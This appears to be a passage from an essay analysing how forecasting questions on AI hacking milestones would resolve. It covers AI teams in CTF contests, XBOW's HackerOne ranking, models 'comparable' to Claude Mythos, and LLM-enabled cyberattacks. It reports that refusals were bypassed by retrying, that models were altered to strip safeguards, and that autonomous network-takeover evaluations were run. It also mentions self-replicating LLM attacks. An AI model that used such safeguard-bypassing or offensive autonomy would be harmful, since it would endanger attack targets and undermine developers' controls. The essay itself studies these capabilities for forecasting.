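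The label "AI team" doesn't guarantee autonomy either. NeuroGrid, a November 2025 contest on the Hack The Box platform, had separate AI and human-only entries. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), people supervised the AI teams throughout, so a win by one of them would not have met a requirement for autonomy.

The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but the gap shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. But the fastest AI teams worked three to four times faster than the fastest human teams, so a contest that ranked teams by speed might have had a different winner.

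The same article covers a 2026 Hack The Box contest in which 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents. Those agents' accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, which probably understates AI's role, since players could also have used a model and submitted the flag from their own accounts. A question that counted any team with an agent would have been almost certain to resolve Yes, but one that required the agent to earn most of a team's points might have been impossible to settle from the scoreboard.

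### Open contests in 2026

In the 2025 capture-the-flag (CTF) contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had fully automated the process. Their software watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flags. The article's author, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated a finish of around 75th in 2026 without a language model.

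Speed broke the tie. By Shapira's account, Veria Labs came first of 688 teams. It ran several different models on every challenge in parallel, while another model passed useful findings between them. Include Security thinks that winning such a contest takes more and better agents, better processors, and therefore more money.

Veria Labs' win is probably the best candidate for an AI beating human teams in an open contest, but it might not meet a strict requirement for autonomy. Include Security writes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could solve everything "apart from a few OSINT challenges", which involve searching public sources for information. Either the winner's agents were better at these challenges than those Include Security described, or people helped. A resolver would need the team's logs to determine which.

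The table compares the winners that could support a Yes:

| Contest | Winner | Opponents | Human role during the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Mayhem | six machines | none |
| AIxCC final, 2025 | Atlantis | six machines | none |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | Veria Labs' agents | 687 teams, many using AI | unclear |
| Car Hacking Village, 2026 | AUTOCRYPT, with agents | more than 80 teams | reviewed findings, chose next steps |

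Hack The Box saw a similar rise in perfect scores, from two teams in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. It changed the challenges over that period, so it doesn't attribute the rise to AI.

In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player who competed for TheHackersCrew, a highly ranked international team, writes that from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, agents could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Teams could leave them running for an hour and then work only on what remained. The player argues that the scoreboard came to measure a team's automation and budget as much as its security skill, and that organisers can't enforce a ban on AI in an open online event.

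BYUCTF's *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* describes an attempt to run a contest with no AI at all. The organisers had to ban 65 teams before they had a top ten. An AI can't officially win such a contest, whatever its ability, because the organisers will disqualify it if they notice. A question tied to the official standings would resolve No, and the result would reflect enforcement more than hacking ability.

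### New formats

In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) offers $100,000 from the security firm OtterSec for contests that can still distinguish between good teams. He blames the problem on the Jeopardy format, in which a team either solves a challenge or doesn't. He argues that once AI can solve nearly every challenge, the remaining differences between teams come down to luck and how much computing they can afford.

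Debono's alternative is to score teams against each other. In June 2026 he ran a challenge in which teams reverse-engineered an online shooting game to learn how it communicated with its server, then wrote bots to beat the other teams' bots. The challenge had no flag to find and no maximum score. Debono thinks the ranking reflected each team's effort well, but he doesn't know how to adapt the idea to areas such as cryptography.

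He also suggests in-person contests, where organisers can restrict software, and live rounds without AI. The final of one Singapore contest in April 2026 was held in person, and 50 people had six hours to solve five challenges. A finalist's account, *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), describes how hard the organisers worked to keep the challenges from being easy for language models. Shapira expects two kinds of contest to develop, one for AI systems and one for people working without them.

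Changes like these are a problem for long-dated questions. A market on whether an AI will win a certain contest by 2028 might end up referring to an event that bans AI, has a separate AI division or no longer exists. PlaidCTF, where Claude solved no challenges in 2025, has stopped running, according to *The CTF scene is dead*. A resolver would probably have to annul a question that named that contest.

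### What a win would still mean

In 2023, an AI winning a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest would have meant that a machine had beaten skilled people, but at BSidesSF in 2026 it could have meant that one team's agents were a few minutes faster than those of nine other teams, which used many of the same models.

The word "any" weakens the claim further. If an AI had a 2% chance of winning each of 50 contests, and the results were independent, its chance of winning at least one would be 64%. Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros*, about forecasting tournaments before 2030, also uses "any". The forecast stood at 98%, and the page lists "One AI victory suffices" among the factors behind it.

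Players who think CTFs will survive reply that the hardest finals are still too hard for AI. Include Security partly supports them, reporting as of April 2026 that AI couldn't solve most challenges on its own at DEF CON or hxp, another elite contest. At the DEF CON final in August 2025, teams solved two challenges with major help from language models, which weren't much use for the rest. Harder challenges are worth more points in these contests, so the ones AI can't solve still decide the winner. But agents had apparently solved hxp's cryptography challenges by December 2025.

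*The CTF scene is dead* accepts that the finals are harder but calls this "the wrong defence", because very few people play in them and most have to get through an easier qualifier first. If agents can solve the qualifier, some of the best human players may never reach the final. This is a good argument about the health of the hobby, but it doesn't make a question about the finals less informative. A small final that agents can't solve completely is a much better test for forecasters than an open contest with 16 perfect scores.

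The Codegate result, from July 2026, is more recent evidence that the finals are still hard, but it covers only one system, and a better-funded entrant might have done better. According to 유's subheading, victory at Codegate came from the way teams combined several AI models, so the AI Hacker may have lost to people with agents of their own.

An autonomous entrant would have to reach the final to win DEF CON's main CTF. It could go through the qualifier, where one joint Brazilian team had about 73 participants in 2026, or the organisers could invite it as a guest. A forecaster would need to know whether a win by an invited entrant would count.

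## An AI at the top of a bug bounty ranking

A bug bounty ranking has no end date, and its owner can change the scoring. The forecasting platforms appear to have no question on whether an AI would lead HackerOne or any other bounty ranking. In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its AI system, also called XBOW, had reached first place on HackerOne's US ranking, and in August it claimed first place worldwide. These claims are specific enough to test how questions with different wordings would have resolved.

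XBOW is an automated penetration tester, software that attacks a company's systems with permission to find flaws. The start-up that makes it had already tried it on capture-the-flag tasks and on open-source programs whose code it could read. On HackerOne, it attacked live systems from the outside, and the companies that ran them judged its reports.

### How HackerOne ranks researchers

HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation, which is a points total. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, every account starts with 100 points and gains or loses points as companies judge its reports. The table lists those points alongside the results that the start-up XBOW published in *The Road to Top 1* in June 2025.

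| Outcome of a report | Points per report | XBOW's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved (the company closed it as fixed) | +7 | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted, not yet resolved) | +7, provisional | 303 |
| Duplicate of someone else's report | +2, 0 or −5 | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 0 | 209 |
| Not applicable | −5, or 0 if withdrawn | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | none yet | 158 |

A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment. It adds 50 if it is at least one standard deviation above that average, and 10 if it is more than one standard deviation below. For example, a $500 bounty adds 50 points if the programme pays $300 on average with a standard deviation of $200, while a $5,000 bounty adds 10 if the programme pays $10,000 on average with a standard deviation of $4,000. A researcher can therefore outrank someone who has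 earned far more money.

The scoring also rewards volume. If each of XBOW's 433 accepted reports earned 7 points, they brought in 3,031 points before any bounty bonuses. A researcher who always won the largest bounty bonus would need about 53 accepted reports to match that.

HackerOne takes back the 7 points for a triaged report if the company closes it as anything other than resolved. XBOW wrote that most of its 303 triaged reports came from programmes that acknowledged the issue but did not resolve it. Up to 2,121 of XBOW's 3,031 points were therefore provisional, so a resolver who checked the ranking a few months later might have found a different order.

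HackerOne also has many rankings to choose from. Its *Announcing new leaderboards* says the site originally had only one, based on total reputation. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* now lists separate ones for countries, types of flaw, high and critical reports, and newcomers. Users can choose a time frame and filter for programmes that pay bounties or those that only accept reports. The country ranking includes only people who have selected a country in their profile, so "first in the US" means first among those who selected the US.

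HackerOne describes another ranking on a separate page. It covers 90 days and multiplies reputation by two percentiles, one for how often a researcher's reports are valid and one for how severe they are. An account with 3,000 reputation points at the 50th and 40th percentiles would score 600, ranking below an account with 1,000 points at the 90th percentile on both, which would score 810. A question that mentions only "the HackerOne leaderboard" could refer to any of these rankings.

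### How many reports XBOW filed

XBOW said it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, but the outcomes it listed add up to 1,044. Companies had accepted 41% of those 1,044 reports and resolved 12%. Of the reports they had already judged, they had accepted 49%.

The same post claims that XBOW reported "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" and that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real issue. XBOW's own figures contradict the second claim, since companies had marked 209 reports as informative and had not yet judged 158. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a count of 285 vulnerabilities but doesn't define it. A question on whether an AI would have more than 250 flaws accepted in a year would need to define "accepted", because the available totals are 130, 285 and 433.

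The severity figures are also hard to use. XBOW wrote that over the previous 90 days programme owners had rated its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Those 885 ratings are more than twice the number of reports that companies had accepted since the account began, so they must include many reports that companies had rejected, marked as duplicates or not finished judging.

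### The case against the ranking

A former security researcher who is building a rival company made a detailed case in 2026 that the announcement had misled people outside the industry. The critic's main points were:

- XBOW led by reputation, not by earnings, and its account had made less than $40,000 since February 2024.
- About 90% of its score came from cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser and one of the easiest to find automatically.
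- Most of the programmes it reported to paid nothing.
- A person checked every report before XBOW submitted it.

The critic has a commercial interest, but much of the criticism agrees with what XBOW and HackerOne have said. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the system's bounties had not covered its running costs, although more payments were due. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins says XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. The article gives XBOW a "reputation score" of about 17. This is presumably its impact score, which runs from 1 to 50, since every account starts with 100 reputation points.

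The 90% figure is the weakest part of the case. A colleague of the critic read it off HackerOne's category rankings at the time, and most of XBOW's reports are private. XBOW says it found a full range of flaws, including some that let an attacker run code on a company's servers. Both claims could be true if the other flaws were a small share of the total. De Moor rejects the description of XBOW's finds as basic.

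The first-place ranking is still accurate. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins confirms it and specifies that HackerOne measured it by reputation. The critic objects to what readers took the ranking to mean, which a question's resolution criteria could have defined in advance.

### XBOW's checks and the human review

XBOW says its system is fully autonomous and "requires no human input". It also says its security team reviewed every report before submission, because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it.

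Before that review, programs XBOW calls validators test each suspected flaw. For cross-site scripting, a validator opens the target page in an automated browser and checks that the attack code runs. Some validators use a language model and others follow fixed rules. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who leads XBOW's work on this, prefers fixed rules because he doesn't trust language models' reports of flaws. De Moor told CyberScoop that between 0 and 10% of findings were false alarms, depending on the type of flaw.

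People also worked on the stages before and after the search. XBOW's staff helped turn programme rules into a form the system could use. One programme removed XBOW because its rules banned automatic scanners. De Moor said that a person chooses the target and may supply login details. After submission, XBOW's team withdrew most of the 36 reports that ended up as not applicable, avoiding a 5-point penalty each time.

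XBOW has not published how many findings the reviewers rejected. If they rejected one in fifty, the review was a formality, but if they rejected half, human judgement was a large part of the result. Without that figure, a resolver could not have settled a question that depended on how much the humans contributed.

### Six invented wordings

The questions in this table are invented. Each has a deadline of December 31, 2025.

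| Invented question | XBOW's result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system lead HackerOne's US reputation ranking at any time? | Yes | Prins confirmed it |
| Will an AI system rank first worldwide by reputation for a full quarter? | Probably Yes | XBOW claimed this for the second quarter |
| Will an AI system lead the worldwide reputation ranking for all time? | No | XBOW claimed only a quarter |
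| Will an AI system earn more in bounties in a quarter than any other US account? | Almost certainly No | Under $40,000 in about two years |
| Will an AI system lead the US reputation ranking with no human reviewing its reports? | No | Staff reviewed every report |
| Will an AI system lead the US reputation ranking if humans may review reports but not find the flaws? | Yes, on XBOW's word | XBOW says it automated all the findings |

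The worldwide question is less certain because the evidence comes from XBOW itself. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, wrote on August 18 that XBOW had "reached #1 globally in Q2" the week before. The second quarter ended on June 30, so a quarter's ranking can apparently still change weeks later, as companies work through old reports. A question that closed on July 1 might therefore have resolved differently from one that closed in September.

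It is also unclear which worldwide ranking Waisman meant. HackerOne began ranking individuals and companies separately around that time, and first place among companies would be a much smaller achievement. A careful question creator would have asked for a dated screenshot showing the filters.

News coverage would not have helped a resolver tell the US ranking from the worldwide one. In June, Jacobs opened *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* by reporting that XBOW had risen to the top of "the HackerOne leaderboard", with no mention of the US. A resolver who accepted any major news report could have resolved the worldwide question as Yes about two months before XBOW claimed the top worldwide rank.

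The question about money has a different weakness, because HackerOne documents no ranking by earnings. If the resolution criteria named "HackerOne's earnings leaderboard" as the source, the question could reasonably resolve N/A even though everyone would agree that XBOW had not earned the most.

HackerOne requires a person to validate AI findings before submission, so no AI system that follows the rules can satisfy the question that excludes human review, however capable it is. The last wording is better because it allows this review but still does not count a human researcher who uses AI as a tool.

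### First place in 2026

HackerOne shows its rankings to users who log in, and most of the public evidence for 2026 comes from companies announcing their own positions. In January, HACKBOX's *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) claimed that another AI product, HACKBOX.AI, came first in the "monthly overall rankings" for the last quarter of 2025. HACKBOX issued the release itself, although the title suggests that HackerOne did, and it does not explain how a monthly ranking can cover a quarter.

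The critic of XBOW wrote in 2026 that much the same freelancers still topped the rankings. Many of them used AI, but the critic's impression was that the freelancers still did most of the hard work. This does not necessarily contradict HACKBOX, since the two may describe different rankings.

The most detailed 2026 snapshot comes from the security company FireCompass (2026), which ran its own AI agent on HackerOne from April to July. On July 17, the agent ranked third in the US for the previous quarter. For the quarter then under way, it ranked second by points from high and critical reports, ahead of XBOW. Both rankings included only business accounts and were filtered for web applications. FireCompass does not name the leader of either ranking.

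The agent filed 150 reports from April to June, and companies had accepted 19. XBOW had 433 reports accepted over a longer period in 2025, but 19 is still low for third place, which suggests that few businesses compete under those filters. FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) nevertheless examines how cheaply AI can reach "the world's top 3". A question on whether an AI would make the top three of "a HackerOne leaderboard" would have resolved Yes on this result.

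Another 58 of the agent's reports were duplicates of flaws others had already reported. FireCompass blames its human review, which ran one shift a day and left findings in a queue while competitors filed theirs. If that is right, a company could move up the ranking by hiring more reviewers without improving its AI.

### Would an AI keep first place?

A forecast in August 2025 on the question "Will XBOW still be first on HackerOne at the end of 2026?" would have depended little on XBOW's ability, because Waisman had just announced that the company was no longer trying to climb the ranking and would concentrate on testing customers' software before release. A bounty ranking covers only those who choose to take part, and a company can leave once it has the publicity it wanted.

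HackerOne also changed who appears on the ranking. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW was a company with venture funding and several people behind it, "not just one person". HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced a split between individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives". By May 2026 the site had a broader label, and HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* describes three views, for individuals, businesses or both. The default is individuals. The resolution could therefore depend on a menu setting:

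- In the default view, XBOW's company account does not appear, so the question resolves No.
- In the business view, XBOW competes only with other companies, many of which may also run AI agents.
- The combined view is the closest to the 2025 ranking, but a resolver has to know to select it.

Asking about "an AI" instead of XBOW would avoid the problem of one company leaving, but it would still be hard to identify the AI. HackerOne has no separate registration for AI agents. Under HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), an account is commercial if it belongs to a company, acts for one, or receives outside pay for its work on the site. A lone developer whose agent finds every flaw would apparently still count as an individual, so an AI could lead the default ranking under a person's name without any label identifying it as an AI.

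Other changes affect how easily an account can collect points. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports that HackerOne began to require identity checks before submission in the third quarter of 2026 and now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. In October, HackerOne gave customers more control over how many reports their public programmes receive, which could hurt accounts that depend on submitting many reports.

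Human researchers are also becoming harder to separate from AI. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague cites a HackerOne survey in which 85% of researchers said they were building their AI skills. She expects routine medium-severity flaws to earn less as AI makes them easier to find. Medium-severity flaws made up most of those XBOW listed by severity in 2025, so a system that found the same mix would probably earn less today.

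### Rankings on other sites

Microsoft's ranking of people who report flaws in its products would be easier to use as a source, because the company publishes each quarter's results in a dated post that a resolver could still check years later. Microsoft's *Congratulations to the top MSRC 2026 Q1 security researchers!* (2026) names Brad Schlintz, wtm and Suresh Chelladurai as the top three for January to March 2026. But two of the top three on its separate Windows ranking are listed as "Anonymous", so a question about AI would still need some evidence of whether a person or an AI did the work.

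The cryptocurrency bounty platform Immunefi has a ranking better suited to a question about money. Its *Whitehat Leaderboard* (2026) combines earnings with the number and severity of paid reports. In July 2026 the leader had earned $14.4 million from seven reports, the second-place researcher $10 million from two, and the fifth-place researcher $3.6 million from 60. An AI system that files hundreds of modest reports could lead HackerOne's reputation ranking but place far from the top of Immunefi's.

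## A widely available model "comparable" to Claude Mythos

The Manifold market on Stephen Casper's prediction has no equivalent of HackerOne's account rankings, so its resolver has to decide how close a widely available system must come to Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that about 50 companies had access. The price was 90% in the newest copy of the Casper market, from June 17, more than two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

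### What Casper said and what the market asks

The market's title attributes the prediction to Casper, but the description doesn't quote him or give a date, so traders can't use it to check the title. His talk from the previous November, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), offers a clue to his thinking. According to its summary, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were "a few months behind" closed ones. His research had also found about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had altered to remove safeguards.

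If Casper reasoned the same way about Mythos, he may have meant that anyone would be able to download an equally capable model and remove its refusals. The market's criteria are much looser, because paid access for enterprise customers is enough.

As with the GPT-5.3-Codex market, an AI wrote the description. The creator left in place a notice that advises verifying everything in it. The AI apparently didn't know what Mythos was, since the background text calls it a "capability-demonstration project or system" and never mentions Anthropic. Mythos is a general-purpose model, and the leak that revealed it in March also described advances in coding and reasoning, according to Polymarket Explorer.

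The title is about whether a comparable system will be available, but the AI also required in the criteria that one be "widely recognized" as comparable by December 31. A model released on December 20 could satisfy the title and still fail the criteria if nobody had tested it by the 31st.

### From "widely recognized" to "preponderance of evidence"

Under the criteria, recognition by any one of "relevant experts, technical benchmarks, or industry consensus" is enough. But a benchmark only produces scores, so someone still has to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as comparable.

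If the capabilities are ambiguous, the resolver is supposed to look for a consensus among security researchers, AI safety organisations or major technical publications. The examples include peer-reviewed literature and the US agencies NIST and CISA. Peer review is probably too slow for a deadline less than nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

By June there was no clear consensus. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. Five weeks later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, the attacks that take advantage of a flaw. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put himself at "50/50" on the title's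 question.

If there is no consensus, the market resolves on the "preponderance of evidence", a much lower standard than wide recognition. A resolver who thought a model was slightly more likely than not to be comparable could choose Yes even if most experts disagreed or had no opinion.

This fallback covers only disputes about capabilities, so it gives no guidance on whether a system is "widely available". Even if a resolver applied it to both conditions, the result could depend on whether they judged the conditions separately or together. If they were 60% sure that a model is comparable and 60% sure that it is widely available, each condition would pass by itself, but if the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%.

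### Which Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published the most direct comparisons. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An AI agent must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to steal some and move between about 20 machines to reach a protected database.

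Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten attempts.

In May the comparison changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

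| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed attempts | none | 3 of 10 | none |

Epoch AI explains that Anthropic had an "early" internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger "April" version, which the Glasswing partners received. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were not necessarily wrong.

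The market's benchmark is the performance "demonstrated by Mythos as of April 2026". By the end of that month, AISI had published only the first version's result, three successes in ten attempts, which GPT-5.5 later equaled. The partners already had the stronger version, but AISI didn't publish that version's six successes until May. GPT-5.5 therefore looks comparable if "demonstrated" means the results AISI had published by the end of April, and clearly weaker if it means what the partners' version could do. Anthropic's April claims, such as Mythos's autonomous attack on FreeBSD, also count as demonstrations, but they are harder to compare with another model's results.

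Ten attempts per model is a small sample. On The Last Ones, nine of the 20 attempts by the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded. If the two models were equally good, Mythos would get at least six of those nine successes by luck about 18% of the time. For Cooling Tower, where Mythos had all three successes, the same calculation gives about 11%. Both results favor Mythos, but neither is strong evidence by itself.

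AISI's shorter tasks are even less decisive. Its first report gave Mythos Preview a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's later figures as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 scored above Mythos Preview's later figure but below its first.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally on AISI's six longest tasks, which would each take a human expert at least eight hours. With a low limit on how much text a model could process, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

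### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Many earlier comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Newer tests still leave room for higher scores. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and awards credit for each of 16 capabilities the model gains, up to running arbitrary code. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Epoch AI cites both as benchmarks that reveal large gaps between models.

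It is less clear that Mythos is better at finding flaws. No unsaturated benchmark measures this skill directly. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities after the launch may partly reflect how much companies spent looking, since Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits. AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

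The market requires similar performance on "vulnerability research, exploit development, and cyber-offensive operations". Because the list uses "and", a model that matches Mythos at finding flaws but lags at exploiting them should not qualify. This wording is the strongest textual argument against counting GPT-5.5.

The choice of units can also make the gap look large or small. XBOW tested both models and reported the ratio of successful finds to misses. The Decoder read XBOW's chart as showing a ratio of nearly 11 for Mythos Preview and roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5, which correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%. Mythos's lead is therefore nearly 50% when measured by ratio, but less than four percentage points when measured by success rate.

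The gap is smaller still when cost is taken into account. XBOW found that letting an agent based on GPT-5.5 work for longer often gave equal or better results for less money. The market has no rule on whether to compare models at the same cost, at the same running time or by the best result each can achieve.

### Who has to have access

The criteria define "widely available" as accessible to "the general public, developers, or enterprise customers" through an API (which lets other software use the model), a software licence or an open-source release. They set no minimum number of users.

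Taken literally, this definition is so broad that Mythos Preview itself could satisfy it, since about 50 companies had access and API credits. The market would then have resolved Yes from the start. No trader can have intended this, so the resolver has to give "widely" a stricter meaning than the definition does.

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI rated it Critical on cybersecurity and claims it is the state of the art in the field, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Free Press Journal's "OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding..." (September 2026). Axios reported the same month, in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools", that only a small group of testers would have its full capabilities.

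Whether Astra counts depends on whether "AI system" means the underlying model or the product. The model may well match Mythos, but the product that most customers can buy won't carry out the attacks. The Casper market's wording, the "ability of an AI system to perform" hacking operations, fits the product better than the model, because a system that refuses a task doesn't perform it. AI Digest avoided this ambiguity in its question on OpenAI's ratings by asking for the score before safeguards.

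The test results may also describe a version that the public can't use. The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026) covers AISI's tests of a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (which screen hacking requests) switched off. A resolver who judged Astra's capability by those tests and its availability by the public release would be combining two systems.

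The answer could still change before the deadline. OpenAI says in "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026) that it plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The criteria don't specify how many more customers would need access.

It is also unclear whether a model that only Americans can use would count as "widely" available. The US government has already suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

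### Downloadable models

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems because a developer can't control who uses them after release. Refusals are also a weak barrier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

The strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by then was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks but only as well as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, which puts it four to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, just before the deadline.

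AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation because GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos's unusually large jump. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that limiting access to Mythos has become pointless. He may be right about the policy, since a weaker model can still do a lot of harm, but his argument doesn't show that any open-weight model was comparable to Mythos in June.

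### How other markets handled restricted release

The creator of Manifold's *Which of the following will be true about the rumored “Claude Mythos”?* clarified on April 9 that limited access like Glasswing's did not count as a release. Polymarket excludes closed betas, but not open betas or waiting lists that anyone can join.

The model's name caused more trouble. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Polymarket's next market, as copied by Orrery, describes it as a "Mythos-class model". Stokastic's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) compares two Kalshi markets after Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September:

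- One required a new model in Anthropic's Mythos tier, which includes models branded "Fable". It resolved Yes.
- The other required the public release of "a model called Mythos". It stayed open, and a contract on a release by the end of the year traded at 25 cents after the news.

The second market had been much more confident before Fable 5 came out. Solflare's June 8 copy, *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, shows a 90% chance of a public release before 2027. Traders who expected Anthropic to sell a model of this class to the public were right, but their contracts might not pay because the name changed. The copied rules also name OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, although Anthropic makes the model.

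Neither Kalshi market depends on how well the model hacks, so Fable 5's place in the Mythos tier doesn't settle the Casper market. Anthropic could release a model in the same tier with its hacking abilities restricted, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Another Manifold market, *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available*, sets a precise test for "comparable". A model must equal or beat Mythos Preview's published scores, such as 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, on at least three of five named coding benchmarks. It must also be available without a waiting list to users in at least the United States. Traders can check the result themselves, although a model could qualify with much lower scores on the other two benchmarks.

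### The best case for each answer

There is a case for Yes even without Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, and it matched the only Mythos result on The Last Ones that AISI had published by the end of that month. It also scored about the same as Mythos on expert-level tasks, and Axios reported that it was nearly as good. Under a "preponderance of evidence" standard, a resolver could accept this as "similar" performance.

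Expected progress in AI also makes Yes more likely. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which implies that a model on the trend would reach the same level around November 2026, with a wide uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. Logan Graham, who leads testing for Project Glasswing at Anthropic, expected Mythos to look "quite dumb" beside new models within a year, according to The Decoder.

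The case for No is that the Mythos model in use in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, a skill the criteria explicitly require. Later models may close that gap, but a developer that considers its model dangerous can withhold that skill from ordinary customers, as OpenAI has done with Astra. In that case, there might be no model that is both comparable and widely available.

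Yes looks more likely under the market's loose wording, especially if the resolver accepts results from AISI's early tests. No would be the better answer to the prediction suggested by Casper's talk, unless someone releases an open-weight model at Mythos's level before the deadline. The 90% price probably reflects how leniently traders expected the resolver to read "comparable" and "widely available" more than how soon they expected the public to have an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos.

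## A major attack that uses a language model

A model can match Mythos on every test without anyone using it against a real target. Metaculus asked about real attacks in September 2023, long before Mythos existed, when it opened *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). The question was whether a major attack would use large language models (LLMs) "in some important way" before 2025. The final forecast from 132 people was 0.4%, and the question resolved No on December 31, 2024.

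### The criteria and the forecasts

Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, a market that copied the outcome from Metaculus, gives the criteria. Credible sources had to report that a major cyberattack, virus or worm that used LLMs had at least one of these results:

- It killed at least one person.
- It did at least $10 million worth of damage.
- It left a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million unable to continue basic functions at any point.

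If none of these happened before 2025, the answer was No.

Metaculus asked the same question about models that copy themselves to other computers without human help, in *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs*. Any such attack would also be an attack with LLMs, so the No on the broader question implies a No here too, provided the damage conditions were the same. The infrastructure question by dschwarz and will_aldred had a much higher threshold of $1 billion. A December 2024 copy from Metaculus shows 10% for the LLM question and 1% for each of the other two.

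Other forecasts on the LLM question were higher. A Manifold page from September 2024 shows its copy of the question at 30%. Metaculus ran a version with a deadline of September 30, 2024, which resolved No. The combined forecast from 32 people was 35%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 25% to 63%. Some of the gap between the versions probably comes from when people forecast, but the wide range on Metaculus suggests that forecasters also disagreed about what the wording covered.

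### How much damage is "major"

The criteria were easier to meet than the title suggests. An attack that stopped a single government office from working for an afternoon would have met the third condition.

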